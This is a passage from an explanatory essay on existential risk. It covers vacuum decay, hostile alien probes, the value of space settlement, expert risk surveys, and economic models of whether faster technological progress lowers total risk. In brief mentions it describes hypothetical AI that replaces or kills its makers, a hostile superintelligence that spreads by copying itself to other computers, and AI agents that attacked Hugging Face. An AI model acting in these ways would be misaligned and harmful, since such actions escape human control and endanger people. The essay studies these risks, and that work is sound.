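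Whether our vacuum is metastable depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) reports that complete stability requires a mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The difference is about one standard deviation, so our vacuum could still be stable.

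If the vacuum of space isn't stable, it should still last a very long time. In *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated a lifetime of 10¹⁶¹ years, and more than 10⁶⁵ years with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the known laws of particle physics hold at energies far beyond any that experiments have reached.

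Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a limit that did not rely on that assumption. The Earth's long survival could be an observation selection effect. For some dangers, we can check other planets instead. For instance, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. But we can't check for vacuum decay elsewhere, because it would kill us as soon as we could see it.

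They therefore used the date when the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most regions of space would be gone before a planet could form so late, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier. The probability that observers find themselves on a planet that formed at time t is proportional to

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets formed and τ is the average time before a given region is destroyed. The time that observers take to evolve drops out, because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

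A planet that formed five billion years after the Big Bang would be 4.1 billion years older than the Earth. If τ were one billion years, that difference would make the Earth's survival e^(−4.1), or about one-sixtieth, as likely as the other planet's. If τ were ten billion years, the Earth's survival would be about two-thirds as likely, and its late formation would be unremarkable. Using a published estimate of f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The second figure limits the risk to about 1 in 11 million per century.

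In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent points out a mistake in the first version. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such dangers strike at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years whenever it formed, so we can't infer the danger from when the planet formed. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay. In the longer version of the paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and apply the argument from the Earth's age to vacuum decay.

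Tegmark and Bostrom also used their limit to assess particle accelerators. Cosmic rays naturally cause similar collisions, and one estimate is that they do so at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth below 1 in 10¹² a year. Kent objected that the most cautious assumptions support a figure of only ten times as often, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 10¹⁰. He also questioned whether even a risk of 1 in 10¹² is acceptable when it threatens all future generations. Neither limit covers experiments with no natural equivalent.

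Vacuum decay is a poor explanation for the empty sky. A bubble that started anywhere in our galaxy more than about 100,000 years ago would already have reached us. If civilisations often triggered one, we could exist only if almost none had arisen in our part of the universe, and we would still need a past filter to explain why they were so rare.

### Hostile probes and hidden civilisations

Aliens could also be the danger. In 1983 David Brin described a galaxy patrolled by self-copying probes that destroy young civilisations. *Cosmic Irony* calls this one of the few theoretically satisfactory explanations of the silence. It has an advantage over explanations based on war or plague because it doesn't require thousands of civilisations to each make the same mistake. One civilisation that released such probes could silence all the others, even if it later died out. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009)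 suggests that the probes might home in on artificial radio signals or search the Galaxy systematically.

A related idea, called the dark forest hypothesis after a novel by Liu Cixin, is that civilisations stay quiet because they fear one another. Ellery connects it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do badly because neither can trust the other. Suppose a civilisation values peace at 3, destroying its rival safely at 4, a war in which both attack at 1, and its own destruction at 0. Whatever the other side does, attacking is better by one point, although both would prefer peace to war. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but a civilisation may be destroyed in the first encounter.

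The result depends on the assumption that attacking is safe. An attack might miss a distant colony, which could retaliate, and it might reveal the attacker to others. If those risks reduced the value of attacking a peaceful neighbour from 4 to 2, peace would be the better choice whenever the other side was likely to choose it too.

Hiding would also be difficult. The Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for more than 500 million years, and a distant astronomer could take that as a sign of life. Anyone who wanted to prevent rivals has had ample time to sterilise the planet. Probes that react only to radio are harder to rule out, because we have been broadcasting for only about a century. Even a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could have heard us and arrived by now only if it started within about 50 light-years.

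Hanson replies that probes able to destroy rivals should also colonise the systems they visit, if colonising requires few resources. This would give them more probes and deny resources to competitors. If the probes' makers feared retaliation, the colonies could conceal where they came from. A galaxy full of such probes should therefore look settled.

Fear alone can't explain the empty sky either, because a few bold civilisations would be enough to fill it. Something would have to destroy them, and if Hanson's argument is right, we should be able to see whatever did. Civilisations might forbid their probes to colonise for fear of losing control of them, but every copy would then have to obey for billions of years, as with the quiet probes discussed earlier.

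### How much safety do settlements add?

Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of being destroyed each century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all n settlements in the same century is 0.1ⁿ. But if 1 percentage point of that 10% comes from a disaster that would destroy every settlement, the chance of losing them all is at least 1% per century, however many there are.

| Settlements | All lost, if risks are independent | All lost, with a 1% shared risk |
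|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

With five settlements, the shared risk makes total loss a thousand times as likely. Settling space is still worthwhile in this example, because it cuts the chance of total loss from 10% to about 1%. But more settlements can't reduce it below 1%, so after the second or third, working on the shared cause makes more sense.

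Settlers also have to replace the settlements they lose. If a settlement has a 10% chance of being lost each century, it has only a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. With three settlements that never helped one another, the chance that at least one lasted that long would be about 1 in 12,500. If the survivors always rebuilt lost settlements by the end of the century, that chance would rise to about 90%. Hanson similarly expects that after a disaster in an interstellar colony, its neighbours would resettle it.

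Settling space would not protect humanity from a collapse on Earth until the settlements could support themselves. A town on Mars that imports its medicines and computer chips would probably die soon after Earth stopped sending them. For many disasters, a refuge on Earth would be cheaper and easier to live in. Even after a large asteroid impact, Earth would have breathable air and liquid water, which Mars lacks.

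### When distance helps

The value of settlement depends on how easily each danger can travel.

| Danger | Other worlds around the Sun | Worlds around other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | yes | yes |
| Overheating | yes | yes |
| Nuclear war | yes, unless it spreads | yes, in most cases |
| Engineered pathogens | partly | mostly |
| Hostile superintelligence | doubtful | doubtful |
| Permanent world government | little | only if settlers leave first |
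| Falling birth rates | a little | more, if cultures diverge |
| Gamma-ray burst | partly | yes, if they are far enough apart |
| Hostile probes | little | doubtful |
| Vacuum decay | no | no |

A journey to Mars takes more than six months with current rockets, so most infections would become obvious before the ship arrived. A disease with a long silent phase, or one carried on purpose, could still get through. It might then spread quickly, because everyone in a sealed settlement shares the same air. Sealed settlements would do better after a gamma-ray burst, since people on Mars would already be living without an ozone layer.

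Distance offers much less protection from a hostile superintelligence. It could transmit copies of itself to any computer that would run them, and it could build ships better suited to space than ours. Ellery sees this possible threat as a reason to develop space technology quickly, but he notes that self-copying machines, which would make rapid settlement possible, need capable AI to run them. If Garrett's timescales are right, the settlements would come too late.

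### Can one colony endanger all the others?

In 2025 a writer on existential risk argued that interstellar settlement would probably make humanity less safe in the long run. A few dangers could spread from one star system to all the rest, including self-copying weapons and artificially triggered vacuum decay. Each new colony is another place where somebody might start one. Travel between stars also takes so long that no central authority could intervene in time.

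If a million colonies each have a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, the combined risk is one in a million a year. The civilisation then has a 37% chance of lasting a million years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. The writer concluded that we should ban interstellar travel until we can send settlers with a system of government that nobody could evade or overthrow. Such a government would need to know about every dangerous activity and be able to stop it. A ban on leaving is also the kind of confinement that Hanson fears.

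Critics reply that humanity will almost certainly build a superintelligence before it has an interstellar civilisation, which could govern each colony from the start. They add that backup copies elsewhere could restore whatever a local disaster destroyed. The writer answers that the first ship might leave before superintelligence arrives, and that backups are useless against a danger that reaches them too. The first point is weaker because, as the writer admits, later and faster ships could overtake an early one.

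The claim that disaster is inevitable also depends on the risk never falling towards zero. If the combined risk in the example halved every 100,000 years, the total risk would stay limited, and the civilisation would have an 87% chance of never suffering such a disaster. More colonies would raise the risk again, so protection would have to improve faster than the civilisation grew.

The argument also holds only if at least one of these disasters is physically possible and unstoppable, which nobody has shown. The writer guessed that there was a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. If it is, and other civilisations exist, staying at home would not protect us from a bubble that one of them started.

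## The candidate filters compared

None of the dangers proposed as the future filter clearly meets all four requirements. The table compares them and shows how technology affects each risk and what kind of evidence we have.

| Danger | Strikes nearly every civilisation | Strikes before expansion | Allows no recovery | Leaves nothing that expands | Effect of technology | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
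| Asteroid impact | no | too rare | unlikely | yes | lowers the risk | frequency data |
| Gamma-ray burst | no | too rare | unlikely | yes | lowers the risk | frequency data, models |
| Overheating | doubtful | yes | unlikely | unless machines survive | causes it, can also limit it | measurements, models |
| Nuclear war | only if the risk never falls | yes | unlikely | unless machines survive | created the risk | 77 years without a war, models |
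| Engineered pathogens | doubtful | yes | unlikely, except perhaps mirror life | unless machines survive | helps attack and defence | past epidemics, judgement |
| AI that replaces its makers | doubtful | yes | yes | no | creates the risk, may help control it | judgement, early incidents |
| AI that kills its makers, then fails | very doubtful | yes | yes | yes | creates the risk | judgement |
| Permanent world government | doubtful | yes | only if it never lapses | only if its machines stay home too | raises the risk | judgement |
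| Falling birth rates | no | yes | unlikely | unless machines survive | raises the risk | birth records, models |
| Hostile probes | possibly | yes | yes | no | unclear | judgement |
| Vacuum decay | no, since we are still here | unknown | yes | yes | little known effect | models |

The AI that kills its makers and then fails comes closest to meeting the requirements, but only because its description already includes the last two. Adding conditions to a danger can make it better fit the lack of visible civilizations, but each condition also makes the danger less likely. If there were a 10% chance that an AI killed everyone, and one in ten such AIs broke down before it could send out a probe, the chance of both would be 1%.

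The best-measured dangers are mostly the smallest. The risk from undiscovered kilometre-sized asteroids is about 1 in 100,000 per century, and humanity's long survival suggests that all natural dangers together come to less than about 1 in 1,000. We can count how often something happens only if it has happened many times, and anything that often wiped out species like ours would probably have wiped us out already. New weapons and AI have no such record, so we can't use the past to put an upper limit on their risk. Climate change is a partial exception because scientists measure it closely and it does great harm, but we can't infer much about extinction from those measurements.

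Indirect measures have the same weakness. For war, Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking how democratic the world is, with extra weight on countries that have nuclear weapons. This measure might help predict how often wars start, but not whether the survivors would rebuild.

The size of a danger also has little to do with how well it explains why we see no alien civilizations. An AI that replaces its makers doesn't explain this at all, but it could still be the largest threat we face. To compare the dangers as threats to humanity, we need probabilities, and for most of the dangers the only probabilities available are people's estimates.

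### Ord's odds

The best-known estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI with goals its makers didn't intend. He warned that the figures were meant only to show the right order of magnitude, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the concern that people may still anchor on them too strongly.

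In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed but gave no new risk estimates. He had rounded most of his earlier estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

Ord thought the climate risk had gone down because emissions were well below the worst path that scientists had modelled, and because the UN's climate panel had become more confident that doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 5 °C of warming. He points out that people lowered emissions by acting, whereas the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide was the same all along and scientists just learned more about it.

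Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire (it since has), and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had stopped funding it. Even so, Ord knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could cause extinction, which is partly why his original figure was low.

He saw no clear trend in pandemic risk after weighing faster vaccines and cleaner air against AI that might help more people make pathogens. He was also undecided about the risk from AI, because governments had begun to take it seriously but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He took some comfort that language models only become agents if somebody turns them into agents. That was reasonable in early 2024, but developers have since built agents from language models on a large scale, including those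 that attacked Hugging Face.

### Asking more people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The medians in the table below come from the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

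The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and most recently asked it about catastrophic risk between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the panel's overall medians.

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those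 companies now publish less.

| Who answered | When | Question | Answer (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause within 100 years | about 16% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause, by 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Same question | 9% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
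| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Same question | 1% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same question | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| Panel superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Same question | 2.4% |

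The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

In 2022, the tournament's AI specialists gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 5% from the 2026 panel. The two groups contain different people, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' figure rose only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

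The estimates depend as much on the size of the disaster as on who answers. In the tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.1%). But participants gave AI the highest risk of extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The same article notes that Ord's 16% is 16 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament's covers only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

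The probabilities are much higher when far less severe outcomes are counted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, was enough to count as catastrophic.

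Self-selected groups give much higher figures than broad surveys. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His work gives him a close view of the newest models, but his figure is one person's judgement.

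### Why debate changed so few minds

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

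People who start that far apart can agree about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the risk. Suppose both sides accept that a finding is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the concerned participant from 25% to 50%. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the finding would have to be more than 300 times as likely, and hardly any argument about the year 2100 is that strong.

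The starting points come from broad views about how the world works. Sceptics tended to regard the idea that humanity would be displaced as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, while the concerned group saw no reason to expect humans to keep control of something more intelligent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw it as an agent that people may fail to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so experts may disagree partly because some don't know the arguments. That can't be the main reason for the disagreement in the institute's project, where participants spent weeks discussing the arguments.

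The two sides also disagree about how people would respond to danger. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to strict safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Nobody has ever scored a forecast of human extinction against the outcome. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. Survival until 2100 would tell us very little about which forecast was better. If one forecaster put the chance of extinction by then at 1% and another at 6%, they gave survival a 99% and a 94% chance, so survival would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.05.

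We can check shorter-term forecasts by the same people. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that, for AI advances that have since happened, the tournament's superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too cautious about those advances, especially the superforecasters. But this check counts only advances that happened, so someone who predicted every possible breakthrough would get a perfect score. People who are good at predicting AI progress may also be bad at predicting its dangers.

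The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cites a 2023 experiment by the institute in which a change of wording altered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who saw the odds of some familiar rare events and answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 15 million.

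AI Impacts tries to detect such effects by randomly giving researchers different versions of its question, one of which sets a limit of a hundred years. All three versions produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. This suggests that small changes in wording have little effect, but all the versions ask directly about extinction. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

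Agreement between estimates is weak evidence too. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% in 2020, and the median researcher gave the same figure at the end of 2024. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same figure from asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learned from text in which people discuss these figures, so their answers aren't an independent check.

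The estimates are still useful for comparing risks of very different sizes. The tournament's superforecasters judged a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 to be 80 times as likely as one from natural causes other than disease. Only a very large error would reverse that order, which the evidence on asteroids and human survival also supports. But the estimates are too imprecise to justify choosing one policy over another because of a difference between 5% in one survey and 10% in another.

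### When one danger makes another more likely

To get a total, we have to combine the separate risks. Suppose AI progress this century is equally likely to be fast or slow. The chance of permanently losing control to AI is 9% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow, so 5% overall. Nuclear war has a 2% chance of permanently ending civilisation, and an engineered pandemic has a 3% chance. (These figures are invented.)

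If AI has no effect on the other two dangers, the chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 90.3%, so the total risk is 9.7%. Adding the three risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts some futures more than once.

But AI could also change the chance of war or an engineered pandemic:

| Effect of fast AI progress on the other risks | Total risk if progress is fast | Total risk if progress is slow | Overall |
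|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| War three times as likely, pandemic five times | 27.3% | 5.9% | 16.6% |
| Both half as likely | 11.3% | 5.9% | 8.6% |

The factor of five has some basis in expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached a certain level in laboratory troubleshooting. An epidemic that ended civilisation would be far less likely, and its probability might not rise by the same factor.

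The second row assumes that the original 2% and 3% left out the effect of AI. If they were already averages over fast and slow progress, linking the risks changes the total very little. For instance, war could have a 3.5% chance with fast progress and 0.5% with slow, and a pandemic 5.5% and 0.5%. The averages are still 2% and 3%, and the total is 9.5%. The total falls slightly because more of the disasters now occur in the same futures, and a future with two disasters still counts as one collapse.

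Some disasters also fit under two headings, so they are easy to count twice. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) noted that its categories overlapped and that it wasn't sure whether a war caused by AI belonged under AI. In the example, if two of AI's five percentage points came from wars and pandemics that the other figures already included, the total would be 7.8% instead of 9.7%.

This problem also affects the newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts that chance at 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause at 15%.

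Some panellists gave AI a large share because they thought it would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while others treated dangers that don't involve AI as substantial too. Even if AI's share is two-thirds, making AI safe isn't the only way to reduce that part of the risk. If an AI system's false alarm could start a nuclear war, governments could prevent the war by keeping AI out of the warning system, or make it less deadly by having fewer warheads.

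## Whether faster technological progress lowers total risk

Technology creates most of the larger existential risks, and it also supplies most of the defences. Whether faster progress makes us safer depends on the balance between two kinds of risk. Standing risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, like the yearly chance of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes from a one-time change, such as the development of superintelligence. Faster progress can shorten our exposure to a standing risk, but it may leave us less prepared for a transition.

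Many writers call these state risk and step risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

### When a year's delay helps

Suppose a new technology would end some standing risk, provided we survive its introduction. Let p be the transition risk if we introduce it now, q the transition risk if we wait a year, and s the standing risk during that year. Our chance of surviving is 1 − p without the delay and (1 − s) × (1 − q) with it. The delay therefore lowers total risk if

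p − q > s × (1 − q)

When q is small, 1 − q is close to 1, so a year's delay lowers total risk if it reduces the transition risk by more than the standing risk for that year.

In both of these invented cases, a year of preparation cuts the transition risk by a tenth, yet the rule gives opposite answers.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Transition risk now | 10% | 3% |
| Transition risk after a year's delay | 9% | 2.7% |
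| Standing risk during the year | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Total risk without the delay | 10% | 3% |
| Total risk with the delay | 9.2% | 3.2% |

In the first case, waiting lowers the total risk for about 15 years. By then the transition risk has fallen to 2%, and another year of waiting would reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points, which is as much as the standing risk adds each year. The total risk, including the risk during the 15 years of waiting, is about 5%.

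Binder built a model of this kind for superintelligence and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent.

The standing risk in the rule includes only the risk that the technology would remove. If superintelligence left the yearly risk of nuclear war unchanged, that risk would be no reason to develop it sooner.

Applying the rule also requires an estimate of the transition risk, and experts can get such estimates badly wrong. Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15.

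### Growing rich enough to be careful

The best-known argument that growth makes us safer is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which starts with a world where the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If progress stopped for good at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1%, we would have only a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Going back to an earlier level, such as that of 1924, might make us safer at first, but we would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

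If there is any ongoing risk of catastrophe, our only hope of a very long future is to reach a level of technology where that risk keeps falling towards zero. Faster progress gets us there sooner, even if the risk rises on the way. If no such level exists, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast we progress.

This doesn't explain why later technology should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that safety is a luxury, and richer societies buy more of it. They write the yearly risk δ as

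δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. People consume a share x of that and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process. The constant δ̄ scales the risk. In the simulation, the exponent on A (α) is 1 and the exponent on x (β) is 2, so doubling A doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. If a society doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same, x would halve, and so would the risk.

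Whether a society gives up consumption for safety depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ, which describes the curvature of utility. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, and to a quarter if γ is 2. A poor society consumes everything, and its risk rises with technology. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and people have more to lose, so they start to give up some consumption for safety, and risk falls. This rise and fall is called a Kuznets curve. If γ is above 1, risk falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely, but otherwise that chance is zero.

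Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses a γ of 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year. In it, risk starts to fall after about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. Jumping immediately to the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because we would skip ten years of risk. They chose some of these settings to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

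### What the result assumes

The model assumes a government that weighs safety against consumption sensibly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version, objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), society might never switch to safety if an AI that runs the economy has its values fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous.

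It also assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a counterexample in which protection improves on its own schedule and only the dangerous technology accelerates. Let the yearly risk be A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of the dangerous technology and t is the number of years from now. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

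The clearest results concern standing risk. If each new technology instead carries a fixed risk when somebody first tries it, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because we run the same experiments sooner. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because laboratories skip precautions, the total doubles, because we face four times the yearly risk for half as long. Good policy can offset some of this increase. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether it covers one risky experiment or two.

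In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, took this to mean that caution should guide the direction of progress but never slow it. That goes too far, because the passage it quotes allows for a finite best growth rate, beyond which faster growth adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument isn't a case against regulation, since growth in their model lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

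### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will ever fall that far. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value because it protects an enormous future. That claim depends on a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon drops sharply and stays low.

To see why, suppose the risk of extinction this century is 20% and we could remove all of it. The table shows how many centuries humanity can expect to survive, including this one.

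| Risk in later centuries | Expected centuries, if we do nothing | Expected centuries, if we remove this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for good | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% for ten centuries, then 20% | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.1% for good | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

If the danger never falls, that effort adds one century on average. Even a thousand safe years add little if the danger then returns.

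According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But he objects that risk in Aschenbrenner's original version came from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this criticism doesn't apply to their newer model, in which technology raises risk directly but risk can still fall because people give up consumption to reduce it. This answers the objection, but the model still assumes that safety spending works well enough to outpace new dangers.

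Others reply by looking for something that would make the drop in risk permanent. Settling space would permanently lower the risk only from local disasters. Superintelligence might help people coordinate and counter new weapons, but the transition to it carries its own risk.

Thorstad's objection doesn't undermine the ordinary reasons for preventing catastrophe, because one century of human life is worth a great deal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little prevention even if they give the future no more weight than usual. But the objection weakens the case for speed. If the danger never falls, faster progress can't make a long future possible, and in some versions of the model it makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

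### How much risk is growth worth?

Minimising total risk leaves out what people gain from growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how many years to use it, then stops and keeps the gains.

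Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With a growth rate of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should continue until v reaches 10.

The value of life, v, rises as people get richer, and γ determines how fast. If γ is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so going from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption (e⁴). If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so v reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

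| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't use the AI at all in any row of the table, because g/δ falls to 5 and life is already worth 6. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table can show what the decision depends on but can't settle it.

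If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth would not justify a large gamble, because each extra dollar adds so little wellbeing that the total has a ceiling. Americans are already fairly close to that ceiling.

The conclusion changes if AI also cures diseases. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and people can weigh them directly against the years extinction would take away. Jones finds that falling mortality could make large existential risks acceptable, even to people who care a lot about the future.

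In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), Tom Houlden extended the model and calculated how long a society should pause. He later found a mistake in his code, and the corrected results include a pause in some cases where the original results had none.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom takes the argument about mortality furthest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today, who can expect to live for another 40 years on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching now increases life expectancy whenever

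(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk of extinction below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a constant fraction each year. His formula for the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It produces these delays:

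| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
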